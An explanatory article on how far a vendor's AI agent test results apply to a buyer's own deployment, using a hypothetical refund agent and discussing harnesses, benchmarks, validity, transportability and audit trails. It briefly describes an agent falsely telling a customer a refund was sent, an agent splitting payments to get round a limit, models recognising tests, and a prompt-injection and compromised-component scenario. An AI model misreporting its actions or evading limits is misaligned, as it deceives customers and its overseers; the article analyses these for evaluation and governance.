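# Whether a vendor's AI test results hold for a buyer's own use, and why AI agents need audit trails

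## What a buyer is given and what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions such as changing a customer's record, sending an email or making a payment. Companies use agents for coding, customer service and office work, and many buy them from a vendor, the organisation that builds or sells the agent. The buyer usually gets some evidence with the product, such as test scores, safety documents and answers to a list of questions. The vendor produced or paid for that evidence, using its own tasks and setting. The buyer then uses the agent for different tasks, with different customers, data and payment systems.

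A buyer has to judge how far the vendor's results apply to its own use. It also needs to be able to find out later what the agent did, because an agent that can pay out money can make wrong payments. This requires an audit trail, which is a set of records of the agent's work that an organisation keeps and protects so that someone else can check them.

A hypothetical retailer buys an AI agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

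### How the agent handles a request

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and puts the same loop at the heart of every agent. For the kettle it would go like this:

1. The software around the model puts together a prompt, a long piece of text with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message.
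2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool, for example to look up the order.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt: kettle, £30, card payment, delivery on Tuesday.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may now ask for the refund policy, and after that for a £30 refund.
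5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the customer and no further tool request.

One request can go through this loop many times, possibly with hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. The prompt grows with each call, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long job the model is working from a condensed account of what happened.

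The model only produces text. Money moves when the software carries out a tool request, and the message to the customer is a separate output. The agent can therefore tell the customer that the refund is on its way when no refund tool ran. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists this failure, along with paying the wrong refund and making up a refund policy.

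Nobody scripts the order of an agent's steps in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses. The expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it stops and asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. This flexibility is a large part of what a buyer pays for, but it is also why no tester can list beforehand every path an agent might take.

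### Who sets which part

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model gets its context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects anything outside itself. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment as separate parts. The broad sense suits a buyer better, since it takes in most of what the buyer can change. For the refund agent the usual split looks like this:

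| Part | At the retailer | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the prompt, produces replies and tool requests | Vendor, which may license the model from an AI lab |
| Default instructions and safeguards | Rules and filters that ship with the product | Vendor |
| Added instructions | The shop's own refund policy | Buyer |
| Connected systems | Order database, payment service, email | Buyer, often with other companies' software |
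| Data and permissions | Which records the agent can read or change, how much it can pay | Buyer |
| Approvals | The point at which a clerk has to agree to a payment | Buyer |

The same model can come with different vendor defaults. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released one model in September 2026 in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

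Buyers can change more about how an AI agent works than they usually can with office software. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes two things that a deploying organisation can adjust. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. One retailer might have the agent draft each refund for a clerk to pay. Another might let it pay refunds under £50 itself and send larger ones to a clerk (IMDA gives payments above a set amount as a typical point for human approval). Although both retailers bought the same product, the second can lose money on a wrong decision by the model before anyone has looked at it.

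The table simplifies how real systems work. In Codex, the vendor's sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach, but it covers only Codex's own command tool. Bolin notes that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails. If the retailer's agent works the same way and the retailer adds a payment tool with no upper limit, the vendor's sandbox will not impose one.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six national cybersecurity agencies, describes a worse case. An organisation runs an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. It adds a third-party scheduling component, skips a proper review of what that component can access, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only once, and the attacker moves to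 neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but it could happen even with a good model. A vendor could test its model very thoroughly and still miss this failure, because the organisation created the weak point when it connected the parts.

The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A refund agent does not clearly fit that advice, because whether it counts as low-risk depends a good deal on the payment ceiling, which the retailer sets.

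More than two companies may also be involved. IMDA lists the model's developer, platform providers, application makers, tool suppliers, the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who use it. One firm can hold several of these roles. IMDA says the deploying organisation remains accountable for what its agents do and should settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in its contracts with suppliers. Where a contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises the organisation to reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk.

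### The documents that come with it

A buyer's folder of vendor evidence might hold five kinds of document.

- A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, its safety tests and its known problems. The September card for Claude runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.
- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the model or agent passed.
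- A red-team report describes what testers found when they deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave or to break its defences.
- A security certificate is an outside auditor's confirmation that the vendor meets a standard for protecting information, such as ISO/IEC 27001. It concerns how the company runs its security, and has no bearing on how often the agent misreads a refund policy.
- A completed questionnaire contains the vendor's written answers to the buyer's own questions. IMDA suggests asking for disclosures on what the agent can do and how it handles data, and for features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of tool calls.

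System cards mostly describe models, but the retailer is buying a model with many other components attached. Singapore AISI warns that a model that scores well on a public leaderboard may still fail once someone adds company data, filters and longer conversations. It treats such scores as a starting point for testing.

*τ-bench* (2024) is a real benchmark that covers refunds, and it gives a fair idea of what a score consists of. It includes a mock shop with an order database, a written store policy and a second language model that plays the customer. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders (*CAST*, 2026). The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can alter records, and is tested on 115 tasks such as cancellations, returns, exchanges and changes of address. When a conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in and checks whether the agent gave the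 customer any required confirmation, such as a price (*Counsel*, 2026).

Checking the final state of the database takes little effort and is objective, but it misses some policy violations. *τ-bench* notes that an agent can issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the store's policy. The agent can still get full marks because the database ends up in the right state.

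The score also depends heavily on which customer-service work the test includes. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and wrote the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older retail, airline and telecom sections. In March 2026 it released a harder section in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a knowledge base. The best model at the time passed 25.5% of those tasks on the first try, and only about 40% when Sierra gave it the right documents. These are launch figures, and the best models have improved since. A vendor in March could truthfully have quoted a customer-service score above 80% or one of about 25%, depending on the section.

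Vendors sometimes acknowledge these limits. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note to the alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Companies test their own systems, each by its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Some customers run their own tests before a launch, as Anthropic reported of early users of Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic published their feedback in its launch announcement, so other buyers still got it through the vendor.

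### Fifty unauthorised refunds

In the example of the invented retailer, the vendor reports that it ran the refund agent on 10,000 test cases. Of these, 80% were routine requests, like the cracked kettle, and 15% were exceptions, such as a return two days after the deadline with a good excuse. The other 5% were disputes, where the customer and the shop disagree about what happened, such as when the customer says the parcel never came and the courier says it did. The agent handled about 95% of the cases correctly. In 50 cases, or 0.5%, it paid a refund that the policy did not authorise.

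That leaves roughly 500 cases with something wrong, 50 of which are unauthorised refunds. The rest could be ordinary failures that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists for customer-service agents, such as wrong information, misunderstood requests and unfinished transactions. The retailer will learn of many of these without looking for them, because customers who don't get a refund they are owed tend to write again, while those who get money they weren't owed mostly keep quiet. The unauthorised refunds, at 0.5% of cases, are therefore the failures the retailer has most reason to care about and is least likely to hear about from its customers.

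The 10,000 cases on their own don't show whether those rates will hold at the retailer. If the 0.5% rate holds, the retailer should expect five unauthorised refunds in every 1,000 requests. The rate could be higher if its customers bring far more disputes than the vendor's test did, its policy has more exceptions, or its order database is out of date. It could also rise if some customers find out what to write to get the agent to pay, or if the retailer has set the permissions differently from the vendor. A simpler shop with a clerk checking the larger payments could well have a lower rate than the vendor's.

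Suppose the agent refunds £400 for a laptop that the customer never sent back, and the finance team notices a month later. The model may have misread the policy, or the warehouse system may have wrongly reported the laptop as returned. The customer may have hidden an instruction in a message, a clerk may have approved the payment without reading it, or a manager at the retailer may have raised the refund limit the week before. Depending on the cause, the vendor, a software supplier, the customer or the retailer's own staff could be responsible. The retailer has little hope of recovering money from any of them if it can't show what went wrong.

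The six agencies describe this difficulty for payments that pass through several agents. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes. Each has only a partial log, and it is hard to tell afterwards which component or design choice caused an error. Running the request again may not help, because an agent can act differently on an identical prompt. The retailer therefore needs an execution trace, which is an ordered record, made at the time, of everything from the customer's message through the tool calls and approvals to the payment. If it keeps a trace for every refund and checks a sample against its policy, it can also start to estimate how often the agent pays unauthorised refunds, and compare that with the vendor's 0.5%.

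## What a vendor's test result is a claim about

Suppose the retailer checks a sample of its refunds and finds that 1% were unauthorised, while the vendor reported 0.5%. The agent may be doing worse than it did in the vendor's test, or it may be doing just as well and the two percentages may measure different things.

### The parts of a test claim

The vendor's 0.5% rate means 50 unauthorised refunds in 10,000 cases. If only 5,000 of those cases ended in a refund, the same 50 make up 1% of the refunds paid. A finance team that samples paid refunds should therefore expect about 1% of them to be unauthorised, and finding that rate would give it no grounds for complaint against the vendor.

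The denominator is one of many details that a headline figure leaves out. A full test claim has five parts:

| Part | What it covers | What the refund vendor would need to state |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The exact version and configuration tested | Which release, on which model, with which safeguards and payment tool |
| Tasks | The test cases and where they came from | The mix of routine requests, exceptions and disputes, and who wrote the cases |
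| Measure | The rule for marking each case | Which refund policy applied, and whether a program, a person or another model did the marking |
| Conditions | The circumstances of each run | Real or simulated customers, one attempt or several, a clerk approving payments or none |
| Result | The number and its uncertainty | 50 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.37% to 0.66% |

The interval in the last row accounts only for chance variation in which cases the vendor drew. It doesn't cover changes in the other four parts, and those changes can matter far more. For instance, Sierra's high and low customer-service scores came from different sets of tasks.

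### A dispute over the object

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

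McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected to the test because part of it went through the company's developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. Some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface.

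Rerunning the test on the version that voters use is the right kind of response to Anthropic's objection. If the results really were comparable, the objection doesn't excuse Claude's election answers. But a company that builds an agent on Claude connects through the developer interface, so the disputed version is more relevant to that company. The retailer's vendor may well be such a company. The right version to test therefore depends on who is buying.

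The same answers also produced two error rates, because 13.9% were wrong or outdated but only 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A chatbot company could accurately quote the lower figure, and a critic the higher one. The October result may also be out of date, since Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

### Measuring the right thing, and measuring it in the right place

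Researchers ask separately whether a test measures what it is named for (construct validity) and whether its result holds for other tasks, people and settings (external validity).

AI developers have used the bar exam to measure legal reasoning, and *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives it as an example of a doubtful stand-in. A high mark shows that a model can answer exam questions, but a law firm also needs a model that can notice when a client has left out an important fact. Ho and colleagues also warn about leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data. The score then partly measures memory, even though it is still presented as a measure of skill.

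A test of a refund agent could lack construct validity even if its results held from shop to shop. The vendor might count a request as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. That resolution rate could be much the same at every shop, because customers everywhere stop writing once they get their money. But it would be a poor measure of whether refunds were correct, because every unauthorised refund would count as a success.

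If experienced clerks mark each case against the vendor's sample policy, the test measures correct refunds well. But the retailer's own policy may have many more exceptions, so the result may not hold there.

The two problems need different remedies. If the measure is sound, the retailer can rerun the test on its own cases to see whether the result holds there. If the measure is flawed, rerunning the test on the retailer's own customers won't fix it, because even an accurate result would measure the wrong thing.

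### Four levels of evidence

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) sort test evidence into levels by how much of the working system it includes. Their subject is alignment, roughly whether an AI system does what the people using it intend, but the levels suit refund tests just as well.

- Model-level evidence concerns what training put into the model.
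- Response-level evidence concerns single outputs to fixed inputs, such as one graded reply to one customer message. Most well-known benchmarks belong here.
- Interaction-level evidence concerns whole conversations, including whether the agent asks for a missing order number or recovers from a misunderstanding.
- Deployment-level evidence concerns the system at work in an organisation, with that organisation's policies, staff and oversight.

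Vishwarupe and colleagues base their main argument on two imaginary medical services that use the same model. One service passes each question straight to the model. In the other, the software makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A patient who asks about a drug interaction will get quite different treatment from the two services. They write this as *B = f(M, S, C)*, where *B* is behaviour, *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools and user interface, so nearly the same as the harness) and *C* is the deployment context. A test of *M* cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference.

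Two outside coders scored 11 existing benchmarks on eight qualities of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). They read the benchmarks' documentation and ran no models. They agreed on 81 of the 88 scores, and later coded five more benchmarks in the same way. None of the 16 measured verification support, meaning whether an answer helps the user check it. Only τ-bench scored above 0 on whether users can steer how the system works, and it scored 1. It scored 2 on both long conversations and realistic workflow, so a buyer of a refund agent has more relevant evidence than most buyers.

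The audit also gives a reason to be careful with tests "based on real customer conversations". WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real chatbot logs, but it marks only the final response against a checklist. A vendor of a refund agent could likewise collect thousands of real disputes and grade one reply from each. It would learn very little about how the agent handles a customer who argues back.

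The eight qualities come mostly from research on how people work with computers. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a list from another field would produce a different audit. They found that benchmarks omit these particular qualities, and how much that matters depends on the buyer.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the model

The audit couldn't show that the missing measurements would make any difference, so the same team ran an experiment. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which left out information the model needed. Each model answered every question under four sets of standing instructions. One was a plain chatbot prompt, and the others told the model to ask for missing details first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Two coders scored the 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the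 model had received.

The average scores for verification support, out of 2, on the 12 incomplete questions were:

| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan first | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude went from a low score to the maximum on every question. The scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, didn't change. Llama scored best with the plain prompt, but with only 12 answers per cell, the differences between its scores could be chance.

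So the same instructions can greatly change one model's performance and have no effect on another's. A retailer that copies another shop's carefully written instructions onto a different vendor's agent can't assume they will work.

The experiment's coders looked for stated uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check the answer, and the fourth prompt told Claude to supply exactly those. Its perfect score therefore partly measures how well it follows instructions. The experiment had no patients or other real users, so it didn't test whether a patient could check the answer more easily.

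The logic behind the claim in the paper's title holds, because if behaviour depends on three things, knowing one of them doesn't settle it, though it can still be useful evidence. A model that misreads simple refund policies in the vendor's test is a poor choice for any shop, and Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that model-level evidence is useful for what it measures. They did not test how well benchmark scores predict behaviour in real deployments, and none of their 180 transcripts came from one. GPT-4o's results partly support the opposite view, since its score with the plain prompt would have perfectly predicted its other three scores, but a tester would have needed to run the other three tests to know that.

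A product can do better in use than its model did on the benchmark, so the paper is wrong to treat evidence from a lower level as an upper bound on claims at a higher level. In the experiment, the plain prompt was the response-level baseline, and Claude did much better than that when the instructions changed. The vendor's results aren't an upper limit on performance for the retailer either, since the retailer's own safeguards could reduce the rate of unauthorised refunds.

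The paper also addresses the practical objection that, if every deployment is different, only tests of the model allow a fair comparison between products. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to keep the scaffolding fixed while comparing models, and to publish it with the score. Their six-line form for this includes the scaffolding, the deployment context and the configurations that the evidence supports. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. If a vendor gives that answer on every line about interaction but still promises that its product will behave well for the buyer, the buyer can easily see that the promise goes beyond the evidence.

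### What vendors write when a buyer asks

Many US cities already ask vendors questions like these. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about an AI product, including how well it performs. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

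Two of the researchers scored the FactSheets on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. On evaluation, 22 got the lowest score. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Vendors that gave numbers usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which gives a result but only part of the measure, and leaves out what was tested, the tasks and the conditions.

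None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, which makes it hard for a city to compare two products or repeat a vendor's test. Public data would only partly solve this, because of the leakage that Ho and colleagues describe. For the retailer, a private set of refund cases that it can inspect might be more useful than a score on a famous benchmark.

Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits. One claimed a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time. That figure would be useful to a city, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

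In the interviews, vendors gave several reasons for saying little. Competitors could obtain their answers through public-records laws. Vendors also didn't want to describe the methods that set them apart. Many had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. The Coalition also lists completed FactSheets in a searchable public registry, and some vendors treated theirs as an advertisement.

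These reasons don't justify every omission. A vendor that knows nothing about a model's training data can still test its own product and report the results. Public-records laws don't apply to a private retailer, which can also sign a confidentiality agreement. Giving away methods is a more serious concern, but a vendor can usually state an error rate and describe the test cases without revealing how it wrote its prompts.

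Kuehnert and colleagues defend the FactSheets as a way to start a conversation, and they don't conclude that the vendors are dishonest. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, an agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. One official said a vendor had given an honest, imperfect answer because it felt safe in the relationship. The researchers advise the Coalition not to certify quality on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and system tests.

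This defence is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from participants' accounts of their own dealings, and the researchers did not measure how often follow-up questions produced test results. The participants had also chosen to work with a coalition devoted to disclosure, so vendors outside it may be less forthcoming.

A contract can also limit a buyer's ability to check what a vendor says. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license an AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A buyer that accepts such a clause can still question the vendor, but it gives up its best way of checking the answers.

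### When the vendor holds back the evidence

Buyers normally see only what the vendor chose to include, and can't tell whether the rest would have changed their minds. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, have had a rare chance to compare Anthropic's public claims with its private evidence. The claims were about catastrophic risk rather than refunds, but a buyer faces the same difficulty.

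In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues from eight numbered claims that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, using the report's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

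The conclusion stayed the same, but the reason for it changed. This matters to anyone who relies on the conclusion later, because good monitoring could still protect people when a stronger model arrives, while limited capability protects them only as long as the limits last.

The review was light and based only on Anthropic's own report. The company could have vetoed it or cut any part, but made no cuts. It redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) much more heavily, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers, which is similar to what the small vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues.

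*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how a public statement can be defensible and still leave out something important. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Readers of the public version would have had little idea how close the estimate was to 2. After seeing the private evidence, METR's staff wrote in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although they agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

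METR had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. An ordinary buyer could negotiate a similar right. The retailer is unlikely to get all 10,000 of the vendor's test transcripts, but it can ask the vendor to state in writing whether it ran other tests of the same agent and whether any gave a rate worse than 0.5%.

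## When a test result carries over to another setting

Even if the vendor discloses everything and its refund agent did handle 95% of the 10,000 test cases correctly, the retailer still has to work out how well the agent would perform in its own shop. Policy researchers know this problem well, because governments often copy a programme that succeeded elsewhere and find that it fails.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

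Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee. California then cut class sizes quickly and on a large scale, but the policy failed. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, attribute the failure to other changes the policy caused. California needed many more teachers at once, so it hired less experienced ones. It also took rooms away from other activities that had been helping children learn to read.

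The Tennessee result was still true, but smaller classes work only when there are enough good teachers and enough space. Hardie and Cartwright call these conditions helping factors. A refund agent also depends on helping factors, such as an up-to-date order database and a written policy that covers most of what customers ask.

Sometimes a result fails to carry over because of how people described the original success. In Tamil Nadu, a programme gave poor mothers of badly nourished children food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Nutrition improved. Bangladesh copied the programme, but nutrition didn't improve, because the mother-in-law ran the household there. She got the food and money but hadn't had the lessons. "Give it to whoever runs the household" might have carried over where "give it to the mother" didn't.

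A vendor can misdescribe its own test by leaving out the conditions that produced the result. It may correctly say that a clerk approved every payment over £50, but the clerk may have caught the bad refunds because they had five minutes for each payment and the order history on screen. A retailer whose clerks approve a payment every ten seconds would match the vendor's description but get little of the protection.

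In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright names two further facts that anyone adopting a policy needs. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people in the new place must have all the support factors it requires. If the retailer knew that both conditions held, it could conclude that the agent will get some of its refunds right, but not what percentage.

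### Working out the buyer's rate

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a way to calculate one. They define transportability as a licence to transfer cause-and-effect findings from an experiment to a new population that researchers can only observe. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can keep the result for each age group and swap in New York's ages:

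*P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)*

*P* is a probability in Los Angeles and *P′* is a probability in New York. The outcome is *y*, and *do(x)* means that the researchers set the treatment to *x* instead of letting patients choose. The age group is *z*, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means summing over all age groups. Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for about a century.

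For the refund agent, request types take the place of age groups. Let *t* be a request type, *r(t)* the agent's success rate on that type in the vendor's test, and *w(t)* the type's share of the test cases. A prime marks the retailer's figures, so *r′(t)* is the agent's success rate on type *t* at the retailer, *w′(t)* is that type's share of the retailer's requests, and *R′* is the agent's overall success rate there.

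1. Every request belongs to exactly one type, so *R′ = Σ r′(t) × w′(t)*. This is true of any shop.
2. The retailer can count its past requests to get *w′(t)*, but it can't know *r′(t)* before it has used the agent. If the agent does as well on each type as it did in the vendor's test, then *r′(t) = r(t)*.
3. Putting the vendor's rates into the sum gives *R′ = Σ r(t) × w′(t)*.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of routine requests, 85% of exceptions and 60% of disputes. The retailer sells expensive goods with complicated terms, so routine requests make up a much smaller share of its requests than of the vendor's test.

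| Type | Success rate | Share of vendor's test | Adds to vendor's score | Share at retailer | Adds to retailer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 80% | 79.2 | 30% | 29.7 |
| Exceptions | 85% | 15% | 12.75 | 40% | 34.0 |
| Disputes | 60% | 5% | 3.0 | 30% | 18.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 81.7% |

The agent is no worse at anything, but failures rise from about 50 in every 1,000 requests to 183.

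The rate of unauthorised refunds, 0.5% in the vendor's test, is harder to adjust because the vendor hasn't said which types of request the 50 cases involved. If all 50 were routine requests, the rate on routine requests was 50 in 8,000, and the retailer should expect about 0.19% overall. If all 50 were disputes, the rate on disputes was 50 in 500, and the retailer should expect 3% overall. So the retailer could face from about 2 to 30 unauthorised refunds per 1,000 requests, even if the agent behaves exactly as it did in the test. The vendor could settle this by reporting how many of the 50 cases fell into each of the three request types.

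Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that developers should keep their results in enough detail for a later user to check a claim about its own setting. They needn't publish everything, since the check could be done by an outside auditor or in a secure test environment. Statisticians are also building scoring methods that adjust for the user's setting. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes a score that weights a language model's results by the mix of cases at a particular deployment.

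### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the rate within each type stays the same and that the original test covered every type that occurs in the new setting. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states both assumptions for AI models that grade other models' work.

A gap in coverage is fairly easy to handle. Suppose 10% of the retailer's requests concern gift cards, which the vendor never tested, and the other 90% follow the mix in the table. The overall success rate is then between 73.5%, if the agent gets every gift-card request wrong, and 83.5%, if it gets every one right. The retailer can also keep gift-card requests away from the agent.

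It's much harder to know whether the rate within each type stays the same, because a type is only a label. Pearl and Bareinboim rework their example so that the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on the treatment here and is only correlated with age. New Yorkers' skill scores differ from those in Los Angeles. If New Yorkers are the same age but learned the language earlier, the Los Angeles result holds in New York as it stands, and adjusting it would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The researchers can't tell from the skill scores which of these is true.

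"Dispute" could be a label of this kind. The vendor might use it only when the courier contradicts the customer, while the retailer's clerks use it for any angry message. Much of the retailer's 30% would then be routine requests from annoyed people, and 81.7% would be too low.

The agent may also change the mix of conversations. A curt reply can turn an exception into a dispute, so if a retailer sorts conversations by how they ended, the categories partly reflect the agent's tone. Sorting by the customer's first message avoids this, but first messages can still change as customers learn how the agent responds. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users write may depend on the model's replies, the interface and the workflow, so past conversations alone don't show what future ones will be like. The retailer's 30/40/30 mix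 comes from customers writing to clerks, and may be different when they write to the agent.

Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. If researchers have to mark every mechanism, no finding from the experiment can carry over. The diagram doesn't prove any of the assumptions, but it lets other people see them and object. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Vendors do the same when they warn that "results may vary", which a buyer can do nothing with. It would be more useful to state the assumption behind the results, such as "These rates assume that the order database updates within an hour", because a buyer can check that in an afternoon.

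If the retailer later measures 75% instead of 81.7%, it may have counted its types wrongly, so it shouldn't immediately conclude that the agent does worse on each type. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* likewise doesn't treat one failed reweighting as proof that the underlying relationship has changed.

### When the rare thing gets rarer

Some figures change from shop to shop even when the product performs identically. Suppose the refund agent comes with a fraud alarm. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of fraudulent requests. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of honest requests alone. In 10,000 requests, the alarm does this:

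| | 10% of requests are fraud | 1% of requests are fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 80 |
| Honest requests | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 64% | 14% |
| Share of all requests sorted correctly | 93.5% | 94.9% |

At the shop with little fraud, about six in seven alarms are for honest customers, even though the alarm's overall accuracy is higher there, at 94.9%. A vendor could quote that figure in good faith, but the shop's clerks will soon learn to ignore the alarm.

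The retailer can expect the 64% to carry over only if its share of fraudulent requests is about the same as in the vendor's test. Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to carry over, because each is measured on only one kind of request, fraudulent or legitimate, and so doesn't depend on the mix. They can still change if the retailer's fraudsters are cleverer than those in the vendor's test.

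The same arithmetic affects a retailer that uses an AI model to check the agent's work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to show that the share of an AI judge's verdicts that are right can change with the mix of good and bad work, even if its error rates on each stay the same. At a shop where 0.5% of cases are unauthorised refunds, a judge exactly as good as the fraud alarm would flag about 5.4% of cases, and only about 7% of those flags would be right. A retailer that treated every flag as a failure would blame the vendor for a failure rate more than ten times the true one.

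### Five conditions

Reynolds compares a test with its target on five points: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For an agent that pays out money, attackers deserve a line of their own. The period can go with the object, since products change over time. A buyer can treat a vendor's rate as an estimate of its own if these conditions hold:

- Same object: the buyer runs the version and configuration that the vendor tested.
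- Covered tasks: the vendor tested each kind of task that the buyer has, and the buyer has adjusted for the mix.
- Similar environment: the buyer's data, tools and staff affect the agent much as they did in the test.
- Same meaning of failure: the buyer would have marked the test cases as the vendor did.
- Comparable attackers: the people trying to cheat the agent are about as skilled, persistent and well informed as the vendor's testers.

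The two settings only need to match in the ways that affect how often the agent fails, and identifying those requires thinking about how the agent works. Hardie and Cartwright suggest a premortem, in which you imagine that the plan has gone wrong and ask how it happened. A retailer might imagine finding £40,000 of bad refunds a year from now and ask what could have caused them.

Even adding a safeguard can change the system that was tested. Suppose the vendor tested the agent without a payment limit, and the retailer sets one at £100. An agent that has to pay a customer £180 might now make two payments of £90, or pay £100 and tell the customer that the matter is closed. The vendor's test can't show how often either would happen, because it had no payment limit.

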